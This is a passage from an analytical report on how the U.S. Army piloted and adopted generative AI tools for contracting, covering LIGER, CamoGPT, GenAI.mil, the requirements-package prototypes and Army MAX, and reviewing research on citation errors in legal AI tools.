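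The Army has not said publicly how many people took part or which tools it compared. LIGER is the only tool that was clearly part of the trial, since it came with #CalibrateAI. According to DefenseScoop's *Army evaluating generative AI tools to support business ops* (2025), Garciga described the others only in general terms, ranging from off-the-shelf software to language models built into existing systems.

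The pilot's start date is slightly uncertain. Federal News Network's *Army readies new AI guidance based on lessons learned* gives November 2024, which would make the trial about five months long. But SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Army Gives Update on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* attributes to Athena observations that Garciga presented in August 2024, before that start date. The article also describes Athena as a program for soldiers' personal and professional development, so SIGNAL may have confused two projects with the same name. Garciga's observations were modest: chatbots were useful when they had a narrow focus and a well-chosen set of files.

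Cost was a large part of the trial because individual Army organizations would have to pay for the tools. Cloud companies often charge by use, so bills rise as staff ask more questions. Garciga told reporters about a command that needed a quick answer to a "national-level data problem". The command had its analysis within 48 hours but needed expensive processors it had not budgeted for. In what may be the same episode, an Army organization used half its budget in eight hours, according to SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Army To Release Research Data from Major Study*. Garciga was considering hard spending limits that cloud companies would enforce.

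LIGER had no fee per user, so its cost per person would have fallen as more staff used it. A tool that charges by use can go over budget if it becomes popular. Swanson had also concluded by January 2025 that the Army should rent computing power for office work, because it would have to replace its own processors within about three years.

Swanson and Garciga promised a list of each tool's strengths and weaknesses, and new guidance, by April. They did not intend to pick a single winner, and Garciga called it a "fallacy" that a big purchase would follow. The list does not appear to have become public. Swanson had left the Army by April, GovConWire (2025) reported when she joined a company's board. In August, Garciga was still promising to say more about the pilot's lessons.

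Other agencies have similar trouble learning from AI purchases. According to ExecutiveGov, the GAO found that they do not systematically collect or share what they learn, and officials told GAO auditors that they lacked access to data scientists who could assess how well an AI system performs.

Swanson had also expected the 500-day plan, and with it the pilot, to inform the fiscal 2026 budget. No public evidence confirms that it did. Military services normally start drafting a budget more than a year before the fiscal year begins. Fiscal 2026 began on 1 October 2025, so the Army probably wrote its first drafts before the pilot launched. Findings from spring 2025 could have influenced later changes to the budget. But if each organization bought AI tools with its own funds, as Garciga and Swanson planned, the effect would be hard to find in the Army's budget documents.

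### What the Army adopted in 2025

The new platform was the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, a website where staff can use language models from several companies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025) traces it to Athena, while ExecutiveBiz's *GenAI at the Army* (2025) credits both Athena and #CalibrateAI. Neither article explains which findings led the Army to choose Ask Sage or whether the trial included its product.

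The contract runs for five years and is worth up to $49 million, which is hard to reconcile with Garciga's remark about a big purchase. It fits better with the promise not to pick a single winner, because the Workspace offered more than 23 models by January 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026). The Army did narrow the choice in another way when it decided to block NIPRGPT in April 2025, the month Athena was due to end, according to Breaking Defense.

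Garciga said about 19,000 people joined the Workspace in its first 45 days. The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025) explains that the first 30 days were free, after which users had to ask their organizations for continued access. Garciga's figure therefore includes people who were only trying it out, and he did not say how many worked in acquisition.

Contracting staff were already using another tool, CamoGPT, a chatbot that the Army's AI Integration Center had first deployed in spring 2024. By August 2025 it had 75,000 users, although it was still a prototype run by a team of eight, according to Comanse (2025) in *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*. The team hosted free models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral rather than training its own. An Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop that CamoGPT has since gone back to being a research tool because the Workspace now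 serves the whole Army.

In the last three months of 2024, while #CalibrateAI was testing LIGER, Army Contracting Command held a competition for the best uses of CamoGPT. *Catalyzing Change* (Groom, 2025) reports that more than 1,800 people attended the training sessions and staff submitted 84 ideas. The command adopted the most useful one, which turns meeting transcripts into minutes and task lists. A second round, against the Air Force, drew 225 entries, 198 of them from the Army, according to *Game On* (Rawlinson, 2025). One of the Army's best entries drafted determinations, the written findings that contracting rules require for certain decisions.

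The command also loaded important regulations into CamoGPT so that staff could ask questions about them, much as they could with LIGER. The command was learning to use one tool while the acquisition office tested another for similar work. A comparison could have been useful, but no public account makes one. *ACC-RI workforce embracing* (De La Cruz, 2025) describes an August 2025 demonstration of a different tool, Ask Sage, to contracting staff at Rock Island Arsenal. The uses shown included drafting the documents that justify limited competition.

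There is no public evidence that the acquisition office kept using LIGER after the pilot. The Army may have planned a longer relationship with LMI. The company's 2024 contract to build acquisition tools for Swanson's office was worth up to $47.6 million, according to Washington Technology's *LMI to bring AI tools to Army acquisitions* (2024). That ceiling is almost as high as the one on Ask Sage's contract, and it makes it unlikely that "no cost" described the whole arrangement, though the Army may have spent far less. LMI now advertises LIGER for maintenance, software development, intelligence and audits, with Special Operations Command as its featured customer, and no longer lists acquisition among the main uses. But companies don't always name their customers, so the Army may still be using it somewhere.

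Army staff have had another option since December 2025, when the Defense Department launched GenAI.mil. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

### What the published figures measure

In October 2024, the U.S. Army set four aims for its pilot. The pilot achieved one, informing a wider trial, when it joined Athena. It may also have encouraged staff to look for new uses of AI, but the only ideas that were counted came from the CamoGPT competition. The Army has published no figures on the other two aims, productivity and accuracy.

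The closest thing to a result for acquisition staff is Garciga's general remark that, in the Army's tests, generative AI did well at breaking down companies' proposals but gave muddled answers about helicopter safety data. Swanson also saw promise in using it to analyze replies to requests for information, the task the Army had described for LIGER. Both results are plausible, since language models are better suited to reports and letters than to tables of maintenance data. But Garciga and Swanson were describing their own projects, and neither gave an error rate or named the tool used.

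The competition produced only anecdotes about time saved, such as the comment "This saved me hours!" on one entry, and the people who entered probably like AI more than their colleagues do. Heather Duffy, one of the organizers, warned that CamoGPT was "not always accurate". Groom reports "positive feedback" from staff who tried a different tool for evaluating bids, but gives no figures.

Officials have given more numbers for other kinds of work. These appear in interviews such as SIGNAL Media's *Army's New AI/LLM Tools Boost Productivity* (2025) and in announcements such as the U.S. Army's *Army business systems team earns top honors from Department of War* and *CECOM ASIC Accelerates Help Desk Support via GenAI Integration*. The table also includes a Defense Department claim about contract writing.

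| Reported result | Who reported it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| AcqBot, a department tool, speeds up contract writing by about 400% | Radha Plumb, head of the department's AI office, in Luckenbaugh | Not stated |
| Planning for Army business software takes over 80% less time | The department, in an award announcement from the U.S. Army | Earlier planning; some tasks took weeks |
| Workspace updates 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week | An Army technology official, in the U.S. Army launch article | An estimate of 10 minutes each by hand |
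| Three people update 30,000 position descriptions in under two weeks | Garciga, in SIGNAL Media | An estimate of 45 people for 30 days |
| Initial review of a new regulation takes 35 days on average | Garciga, in SIGNAL Media | Up to 120 days before |
| Help desk resolves requests in 0.71 days | The support center, in the U.S. Army announcement | One day before AI |

The 400% figure for AcqBot is the only one about writing contracts, and it does not come from the Army. Plumb said people still checked the text at every stage, but did not say whether the figure included the time they spent checking.

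The figures of 300,000 and 30,000 job descriptions may refer to the same project, despite the tenfold difference. The launch article's estimate of 50,000 hours of manual work came from multiplying 300,000 descriptions by 10 minutes each. Ask Sage then presented this estimate in a National Law Review announcement as more than 50,000 hours saved, without subtracting the time staff spent using the tool. In Garciga's version, three people working eight hours a day for ten days would have had about half a minute for each of the 30,000 descriptions. That is hardly enough time to read one, let alone verify what the tool had changed, as Army guidance required.

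Garciga's figures for regulations compare an average with a maximum. If the old process took from 20 to 120 days, its average could have been much closer to 35 than to 120.

The help desk's figure is better because staff used the same measure before and after they introduced AI. But the 29% improvement between January and March 2026 could partly reflect easier requests or other changes. A similar help desk without the tool would have made a useful comparison.

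### How to test such a tool

Task Force Lima (2024), the Defense Department's working group on generative AI, recommended placing test and evaluation teams inside pilots. In the Army's pilot, such a team would have had to study individual tasks at first, because most of the largest purchases that reached the solicitation stage on the first day would still have been unfinished when the pilot ended.

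The team could, for example, recruit 40 contract specialists and give each two similar jobs, such as summarizing a dozen companies' replies to a request for information. Each specialist would do one job with LIGER and the other with the usual search tools and templates. The team would randomly choose which job used LIGER and which came first, so that neither an easier job nor practice from the first one favored LIGER. Because each specialist would work both ways, the test would also avoid measuring only enthusiasts. Simply comparing 2024 with 2025 would be much weaker, because many experienced staff left in between.

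The team should time each job until the document is fit to use, including time spent on prompts, checking and corrections. Experienced contracting officers would then look for errors without knowing which documents LIGER had helped write, since someone who distrusts AI might search those more carefully. The team would first have to remove the AI labels that Army guidance requires and make the citations look alike. It should also weight errors by the harm they could do, so that a wrong approval limit counts more than a clumsy sentence. The team could put an expired guide in the document collection to see whether staff catch outdated sources.

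The cost of the tool goes beyond the license. The Mack Institute at the Wharton business school advises organizations adopting generative AI to budget for upgrading their existing systems, training staff and maintaining the tool. Organizations incur some of these costs before the tool saves any time.

Counting all the work can change the result completely. In this invented example, a specialist writes the description of work for a generator maintenance contract:

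| Work | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| Checking | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Corrections | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Total | 8 hours | 8 hours |

The tool saves no time overall. It writes the first draft six times as fast, which an official who timed only that step could truthfully report as a 500% increase in speed, but the draft takes longer to check. A specialist who writes the document herself looks up the rules as she goes. When the tool writes it, she has to trace each requirement back to its source and find out whether anything is missing.

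The tool could still save time. If good citations cut checking to two hours and corrections to one, the total would fall to four hours, half the original time. The specialist could also finish in three hours by skimming the draft for an hour and spending another on the mistakes she noticed. But if she missed a wrong repair deadline and the contracting office sent the package back, fixing it might take five more hours, bringing the total back to eight. A test that timed her only until she submitted the package would still show five hours saved.

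## What AI tools do Army contracting staff use or test in 2026?

Army contracting staff use language models through GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's AI portal, and have a few tools made for particular contracting tasks. Tools that prepare whole sets of documents or carry a request through to a published solicitation were still prototypes or pilots when the Army last described them.

| Tool | Task | Latest public status |
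|---|---|---|
| Agents on GenAI.mil | Market research reports; drafting and reviewing descriptions of work | In use across one contracting brigade since April 2026 |
| DORA | Routine steps in checking whether a company is fit for a contract | In use |
| FAST TRACK | Comparing bids with the solicitation | In use at Rock Island |
| Requirements package tools | Drafting the package and keeping its documents consistent | Prototypes, in tests at three centers from January 2026 |
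| Army MAX | Preparing and posting solicitations for services | Pilot, August 2026 |
| ATLAS | Adding AI to the Army's contract writing system | Plan, April 2026 |
| CCaR AI | Spotting risks and automating tasks for acquisition and finance staff | Company's product launch, July 2026 |

### GenAI.mil in a contracting office

The department opened GenAI.mil to its military staff, civilians and contractors in December 2025. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, emailed staff that the tool was already on their desktops, Joint Base San Antonio reported. The portal started with a government version of Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026, and all three are cleared for Impact Level 5, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. The Army ran LIGER at the same level. The portal's version of ChatGPT lets staff store files, group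 their work into projects and build custom assistants for repeated tasks.

The department had also planned to offer Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic wanted the contract to prohibit using it for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. The department then labeled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products. Vincent reports that a federal judge ruled the designation illegal in late August. The dispute affects which models a contracting office can use, although it wasn't about contracting. An office that switches models would have to retest its instructions on the new one.

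Use of the portal has grown quickly, though the reported figures measure different things. The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* announced more than a million unique users two months after the launch, and DefenseScoop (2026) reported 1.2 million in April. In September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said 1.7 million of the department's three million people had used it. That total includes anyone who tried it only once. Mazol estimated that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026).

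Two published figures conflict with Mazol's. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gave 1.5 million "daily users" in June, three times Mazol's later estimate. This was probably the total number of users, because DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) gives the same number without "daily". A day after Harper's article, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure from the department's chief AI officer that was higher than Mazol's total. A portal's weekly users can't exceed its total users, so either Mazol's total was out of date or the two officials were counting differently. None of the figures shows how many users work in contracting.

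DVIDS (2026), the military's news and image service, gives the clearest account of routine use by contracting staff. It reports that the 418th Contracting Support Brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, began using three AI agents on 8 April 2026. Each agent is a set of saved instructions for a model to follow on a particular job, so staff don't have to write a new prompt each time. One helps produce market research reports. Another drafts performance work statements, which describe the results a contractor must achieve, and the third reviews them.

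Both contract specialists and the units they buy for can use the agents. For a generator maintenance contract, a battalion could draft the work statement, run it through the review agent and correct obvious gaps before sending it to the contracting office. That could spare both sides a round of corrections. But the agent can only review the information it receives, so it could flag a missing repair deadline but couldn't catch that the draft lists 40 generators when the battalion has 60.

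The brigade can also share the instructions with other offices in Army Contracting Command, which can adapt them to their own templates. The 905th Contracting Battalion is doing something similar. This spreads a useful tool at little cost, since the portal and its models are already in place. But if the instructions contain an outdated rule, every office that copies them will have the same error, and someone has to keep track of which offices have a copy. According to DVIDS, the agents speed up document production and improve quality and compliance, but the article gives no times or error counts.

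The department is also moving other reference tools to the portal. According to the War Department (2026), it moved its policy search tool, GAMECHANGER, in June, with the aim of making it available to all employees. Contracting staff could then look up a policy in the same place where they draft a document. But more use requires more computing power, and Cameron Stanley, the chief AI officer, said at the conference Harper covered that the department didn't have enough. He wanted staff to use models no larger than a task requires. Smaller models would suit many contracting tasks, since filling in a standard form is easier than analyzing a complicated price proposal.

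### From competition entries to working tools

The brigade's agents resemble ideas from Army Contracting Command's 2025 AI competition. One of the command's leading entries used the Army chatbot CamoGPT to read a performance work statement and build a performance requirements summary, a list of the standards a contractor must meet. Another handled contract closeout, the paperwork after a contractor has finished. Rawlinson describes how CamoGPT wrote the emails requesting updates, while ordinary Microsoft software sent them and stored the replies. Late closeouts cost money, but most of this work is sending reminders, and a language model is only a small part of the solution.

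Heather Duffy, who helped run the competition, wanted to turn the entries into standard processes. The command was also developing an AI master class for its staff. Groom listed the same leading entries in his review of 2025 but did not say how many offices had adopted them.

Evidence of use is clearer for two specialized tools, DORA and FAST TRACK. DORA (Determination of Responsibility Assistant) uses robotic process automation to carry out steps in deciding whether a company is fit to receive a contract. The contracting officer still makes the decision, according to Jewell, who heads an innovation branch at the Detroit Arsenal center. FAST TRACK, built by the command's technical staff, compares proposals with the solicitation and drafts findings for evaluators. Rock Island was using it by December 2025, and the U.S. Army's *Strategic IT team increasing efficiency in their requirements*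 describes another contracting team using it. FAST TRACK's role in judging bids raises legal questions that don't arise with a tool for writing reminder emails.

Jewell argues for starting with small tasks. His example is an automated process that cuts a 30-minute job to five minutes, and the time saved adds up when hundreds of specialists do the same job. For longer documents, he thinks a model should produce 70 to 90% of the finished product, and a professional should question the draft and complete it. These percentages are a goal, and they don't translate directly into time saved, because the last 10% of a work statement may take longer than the rest if it specifies how quickly the generators must run again.

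### The Smart Contracting Initiative

Army Contracting Command is also looking for contracting-specific tools under its Smart Contracting Initiative. *Army Expands AI-Enabled Acquisition Effort With Source Selection Tools, ARP Prototypes* (Smith, 2026) traces the initiative to the command's August 2025 request for AI tools. The command's center at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland ran the request on behalf of the Army's chief of staff and two higher headquarters. The command wanted to address slow awards, manual drafting, repeated approvals and human error, and to improve compliance with the rules.

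Companies had to submit short descriptions of their proposed solutions. The center extended the deadline by two weeks, to 26 September, so companies could read its answers to their questions. It judged proposals as they arrived and made three awards with fiscal 2025 money before a government shutdown interrupted the work. By 10 December it had finished the first phase of evaluation. In its update, Army Contracting Command did not name the three winners, but told companies it might make more awards if fiscal 2026 money became available.

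In January 2026, staff at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Detroit Arsenal and Rock Island began testing AI prototypes. The best-documented ones help prepare acquisition requirements packages. Smith presents these tests as an early result of the 2025 request, but at least three of the prototypes predate it. According to Christ, the Army's Small Business Innovation Research program, which pays small companies to develop new technology, funded them in September 2024. Other prototypes may have come from the 2025 awards.

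The idea came from Program Executive Office Enterprise, which manages the Army's business software. Sweetspot's *A/I Enabled ARP, Select, and Monitor*, a summary of the 2024 funding notice, lists a budget of up to $2 million over 24 months. The Army wanted a system that would draft contract documents, making packages faster to prepare and less dependent on how much each program's staff knew. Proposals were due on 13 June 2024, five days before Swanson, from a different Army office, announced her pilot of a general tool for finding and summarizing information.

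By fall 2025, the office had used one prototype for two contract awards, both for supplies. The tests that began in January cover services and a wider range of goods. Services should be a harder test, because a buyer can identify a laptop by its model number but has to describe what counts as good generator maintenance.

Christ reports that the tool can reduce preparation from weeks to hours, and sometimes minutes. She does not say which packages she is referring to or how the time was measured. The two figures may also measure different things. If a package takes three weeks because staff spend 20 hours writing it and the rest of the time waiting for replies, software that produces a draft in an hour does not cut the whole process to an hour, because the unit still needs the replies.

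No public account appears to give the testers' own results or the views of the contract specialists who had to correct the drafts, who are best placed to judge the prototypes. Christ quotes only Patrick Colleran, director of acquisition management at the office that proposed the tool, who thinks it has "caught lightning in a bottle". Katie Thompson, the deputy head of the Aberdeen center, said in ExecutiveBiz's *How Are Army Contracting Changes Accelerating Capability Delivery?* that AI and automation were helping to "significantly reduce execution timelines". She did not give figures or name the tools, and the interview promoted her speech at an industry conference.

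### From answers to a requirements package

Christ explains what the requirements package tools are for but not how they work internally. The 2024 notice asked for an "expert system", which traditionally means software that applies specialists' rules to a user's answers. The Defense Department already had a simpler tool of this general kind. According to *PGI 237.102-77 Acquisition requirements roadmap tool*, part of the department's contracting guidance, it turns a unit's requirements into three draft documents using templates and standard text that the user can change.

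Based on these descriptions, a newer tool probably works roughly as follows, though each company's version may differ. The example is again a battalion that needs generator maintenance.

1. The user answers questions about the purchase. How many generators are there, where are they, and how soon must a broken one run again?

2. The software uses the answers to decide which documents the package needs. If only one company can do the work, for instance, it adds a justification for limiting competition.

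3. It copies each answer into every template that needs it. A 24-hour repair deadline goes into the work statement, the list of performance standards and the plan for inspecting the contractor's work.

4. A language model writes passages that a template can't supply, such as an explanation of why the battalion needs such quick repairs.

5. The software compares the documents and looks for contradictions. If the battalion changes the deadline to 48 hours, the tool updates it throughout the package.

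6. The user reads and corrects the drafts, then downloads them.

The fifth step may save more time than the writing. A package can run to hundreds of pages, and Colleran describes teams trying to keep repeated, sometimes conflicting details consistent while the requirement is still changing. If one document sets a 24-hour deadline for repairs and another sets 48 hours, bidders will ask which is right, and a losing bidder may later complain that the solicitation was unclear.

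Consistency can also hide a mistake. When people write the documents separately, a reviewer can spot an error from a contradiction between them. If the user mistakenly enters 240 hours for the repair deadline, a tool that copies answers perfectly will put the same ten-day deadline in every document. To catch the error, the reviewer then needs to know what the battalion wanted.

People therefore still do much of the work around the tool. The battalion has to find the facts and decide what it needs, and contracting staff check the finished package for accuracy. In February 2026, users also had to download the files and move them by hand into the Army Contract Writing System, the software staff use to prepare contracts. This takes time, and someone could upload an old version. Colleran wanted a direct connection that would fill in the solicitation and send the supporting documents to the official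 contract file.

### Army MAX

Army MAX (Army Marketplace, Automation, and eXecution) is a platform meant to handle a request for services in one place, from the unit's submission to the published solicitation. Sgt. 1st Class Angela Kim, a contracting officer at Rock Island, and Ben Graw, a contract specialist there, developed it with the command's technical staff in Huntsville, Alabama. The platform is for services in general, which could include generator maintenance, although the headline of the August announcement refers to buying AI services.

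The battalion would enter its needs through a series of guided screens connected to its contracting office. According to Urbaniak, the platform's AI then "validates the requirement", flags missing documents, helps build the solicitation package and posts to SAM.gov, the federal website for contract opportunities. The battalion and the contracting office would work in the same system instead of exchanging documents and entering the same information twice.

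Finding a missing document, such as a cost estimate, is fairly simple because the platform can compare the files with a list of what this type of purchase requires. Validating a requirement could mean anything from checking that the user has filled in every field to judging whether the request makes sense, and Urbaniak doesn't specify which. An AI system might reasonably question a one-hour repair deadline at a remote base, but it can't decide whether the battalion's mission justifies paying for repairs that fast.

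Posting the notice has more immediate consequences, because companies start preparing bids based on it. The announcement does not mention whether a contracting officer must approve the package inside Army MAX before it goes out. The Army's general guidance on generative AI would still require someone to verify the text before using it. Requiring the officer's approval for every posting would be a simple safeguard.

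Graw said that a furlough, licensing problems and cybersecurity approval had made the work stressful. Such obstacles are common for government software and can take longer to overcome than building a first version. Future versions are supposed to include a menu of services, let companies submit quotes and connect to systems that generate the contract. The platform would then cover the process from the unit's first request to the award.

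The pilot will test whether Army MAX shortens lead times, produces packages that comply with the rules and is easier for units and contracting officers to use. These measures are sensible, but the official lead time would not cover most of the platform's current work, which comes before the solicitation. The Army does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

The platform overlaps with the requirements package tools because both help a unit assemble the documents for a solicitation. The command was testing those tools at Rock Island while Kim and Graw worked on Army MAX there. One system could draft the package and the other could move it through the process, but the public accounts don't mention a plan to connect them.

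In July 2026, Integrated Data Services launched CCaR AI, which it advertises to Army acquisition and finance teams for generating insights, detecting risks and automating tasks (Edwards, 2026, *IDS Launches CCaR AI for Army Acquisition Teams*). The launch is not evidence that contracting staff have adopted the tool or that it works as advertised.

### What contracting leaders want next

The Army's contracting leaders discussed this growing collection of tools at the Pentagon on 22 and 23 April 2026. Kimberly Buehler, the Army's senior procurement official, chaired the meeting, which also covered the changing work of contracting staff. At the meeting, the Army launched the Procurement Capability Advisory Board to oversee tools for the whole purchasing process. It replaced a board that dealt only with the Army Contract Writing System, so one group can now consider whether two offices are building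 the same tool.

The leaders also presented a plan for ATLAS, the Acquisition Total Life cycle Automation System. It would add a layer of software to the contract writing system and turn it into what McCreary and Stock call a "fully AI-enabled platform". The Army had only recently moved to that system from an older one, and adding to it should be less disruptive than switching systems again.

ATLAS is supposed to save at least 40% of the time per contract, which is a demanding target if AI helps mainly with documents. McCreary and Stock don't specify whether the Army means staff time or days until award. If it means staff time, and document work takes up, say, 60% of that time, ATLAS would have to cut document work by two thirds, even after counting the time staff spend checking its output. If it means days until award, waiting for approvals and for companies' proposals matters too.

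They also credit Buehler's automation team with more than $30 million a year in "cost avoidance", an estimate of spending that the Army would otherwise have needed. That is roughly $3,750 a year for each of the Army's 8,000 or so contracting staff. The estimate is plausible if the tools save each person some time every week, but without seeing the method, outsiders can't tell whether the Army spent less. The team demonstrated two tools, AI-Powered Public Square and PAMela, at the meeting.

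Craig Stiller, who leads the team, said AI should support human judgment and that its value depends on expertise. Relying on expertise is difficult when staff leave, and leaders discussed the effect of the Deferred Resignation Program on contracting staff, along with certification and talent management. They also promoted the role of "Army Business Advisor", in which contracting staff help commanders plan purchases earlier. AI might free time for this role, but staff who have to check AI drafts and cover for departed colleagues may have little time left for it.

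Remarks in July by Danielle Moyer, who runs the Aberdeen Proving Ground center, suggest that paperwork is only part of the delay. Bennet calls her executive director of the whole command, but Bennet's source, GovCIO Media's *Army Seeks Faster Software Buying Through Contracting Changes*, places her at Aberdeen. The article's figures of more than 1,000 contracting professionals and about $15 billion a year also fit one center better than the whole command, since Redstone alone awarded more than twice that amount in 2025.

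Moyer said that every program then waiting for an award at her center was waiting because of pricing. Contracting officers have no specific framework for pricing commercial software, and they may compare a specialist engineer's rates with those of general IT staff. The company then objects, and the award stalls. A tool that finds good comparisons for the engineer's rate might help resolve this dispute, but drafting the work statement in minutes doesn't. Jewell recommends using AI to check prices across thousands of items so that analysts can concentrate on the unusual ones.

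Most of Moyer's own remedies were changes to contracts and rules. She wanted to combine repeated purchases of the same software, pay according to a product's value and bring back sealed bidding for some technology. The government would test products first, then ask the companies whose products passed to submit only a price, and award the contract to the lowest bidder, all within 30 days. Nobody would have to write or evaluate a long proposal. She had also led a team that removed more than 75% of the command's supplement to the federal buying rules in 12 weeks, which left fewer requirements for contract specialists or AI tools to check.

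She mentioned AI tools for contracting only briefly. According to GovCIO Media, the command was developing a "smart contracting tool" as part of an effort to let commanders buy software as easily as they could on a commercial marketplace. The article does not connect this tool to the prototypes that staff at her center had been testing since January. Contracting officers there each handle about 300 actions a year, on subjects from communications equipment to chemical defense, which leaves them little time to learn any one market well enough to spot wrong prices in a confidently worded AI draft.

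## How far can citations and human review be trusted?

A citation in an AI answer usually leads to a real document on the right subject, but the document less reliably supports the answer, and the citation doesn't show whether the document is still in force. Human review is harder to assess because no public study appears to have measured how often contracting staff catch mistakes in AI drafts. The Army relied on both citations and human review for #CalibrateAI, and its general guidance on generative AI still relies on human review.

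### Three ways a citation can fail

Take the invented office that wants $800,000 of generator maintenance. Its 2024 guide lets the contracting officer approve up to $1 million. The tool's citation could fail in any of these ways:

| Failure | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The answer cites a 2023 approval memo that nobody wrote | Trying to open the memo |
| Unsupported claim | The answer cites the 2024 guide for a limit of $2 million | Reading the cited passage |
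| Outdated source | The answer cites the 2021 guide, accurately, for its limit of $500,000 | Finding out what replaced the guide |

Software can check in seconds whether a cited document exists, but a person needs a few minutes and some knowledge of the subject to read the passage and check it. A source can pass both checks and still be outdated.

*ReportBench* (2025), a test of AI research tools, describes a claim about counting bus passengers from video that cited a nonexistent web page. It also describes a subtler mistake by OpenAI's Deep Research, which credited a real paper to a researcher named Kulkarni, who had published on the same subject but was not an author of that paper. A reader who knew the field slightly might have trusted the citation because the name was familiar.

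Invented sources are still fairly common when tools search the open web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) puts the share of fabricated web addresses at 3 to 13%. A tool that searches a fixed set of Army documents and takes its citations from its own record of where each passage came from has much less opportunity to invent a source. For such a tool, unsupported claims and outdated sources are the bigger worry.

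### Legal research tools in 2024

Legal research tools resemble a contracting assistant because both must find the exact wording of a current rule. LexisNexis promised lawyers "hallucination-free" citations, and Thomson Reuters said its product avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not later drop those the tools answered correctly, and scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source for a claim the source did not support.

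| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a document collection. But a tool can also have a low hallucination rate because many of its answers are incomplete. Nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers contained a hallucination.

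The questions were harder than those in a typical day's work. About a third concerned differences between courts or recent changes in the law, and another 11% contained a false assumption. But the tools also made many mistakes on general legal questions, including some from bar exam preparation.

Some of the mistakes would be hard to spot in a hurry. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had held. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI cited a still-valid decision that described a legal standard the Supreme Court had since overturned. Removing expired documents from the collection would not have prevented this second error. A contracting office could have the same problem if a current training handbook quoted an old approval limit.

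Filtering out citations to overruled cases can even make errors harder to catch. In several answers, Westlaw's tool repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case, so readers lacked the one clue that might have shown them the point was outdated. Magesh and colleagues suspected that the software left out citations to overruled cases after it had used their text.

### Newer results

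In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) analyzed eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four language models. The 317 questions covered the EU's data protection regulation, in English, and Luxembourg's civil law, in French. The researchers broke each answer into individual claims and counted those that the evidence contradicted or did not support.

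The best system used word matching and GPT-5. Only 1.5% of its claims about the regulation were unsupported, so a vendor could advertise such a tool as 98.5% accurate, but 20% of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The answers were long, averaging about 18 claims. If each claim independently had a 98.5% chance of being supported, all 18 would be supported in about 76% of answers (0.985^18), and the other 24% would contain an error. The actual figure was a little lower because errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

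On Luxembourg's civil law, the same system gave shorter answers, and 8% of them contained an unsupported claim. The systems with the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did much worse. In the worst cases, nearly half their answers contained an unsupported claim. Das and colleagues also give a narrower count that includes only contradicted claims. For the best system on the French questions, this count is higher than the broader one, which should be impossible by definition, so the broader count is safer to use.

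Questions framed for legal experts generally produced fewer hallucinations than questions framed for officials or ordinary citizens. This matters for tools that Army units use themselves, because a battalion's maintenance chief will phrase a contracting question less precisely than a contract specialist. In a separate set of 142 questions that people wrote by hand, those with a false assumption also caused problems. A contracting example might be "How long does the head of the office take to approve an $800,000 purchase?", when the purchase doesn't need that approval.

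The study compares claims with supporting evidence, so an answer that accurately repeats an expired rule could pass. It therefore does not establish how often legal tools give outdated answers.

Tools that search the web and write long reports have a worse record. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 130 research questions to 14 models. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims that cited them.

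More searching made unsupported claims more common. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links remained as good as before. The researchers suspect the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many passages. Market research is the contracting task most like this kind of extended searching, and its reports look more thorough when they draw on more searches.

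The scoring was strict, however. Another AI model judged whether each page supported the claim, and uncertain cases counted as failures. People had first reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments. A citation at the end of a passage was also treated as covering every uncited sentence before it, including some that the model being tested may not have meant it to cover. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* quotes another evaluation, which found citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. To learn how accurate its own tool is, an office will have to test it on its own documents.

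### Tests on procurement rules

AI tools have been tested less on American procurement rules. *Leveraging Generative AI for Validating the Quality of DoD Acquisition Packages* (Nangia and Wardwell, 2025) describes a Navy trial of NIPRGPT, the Air Force tool that the Army later blocked. The Navy team gave the tool the template for justifying limits on competition, along with justifications that had already gone through formal review. The tool's comments matched four of the reviewers' five on one document and six of seven on another.

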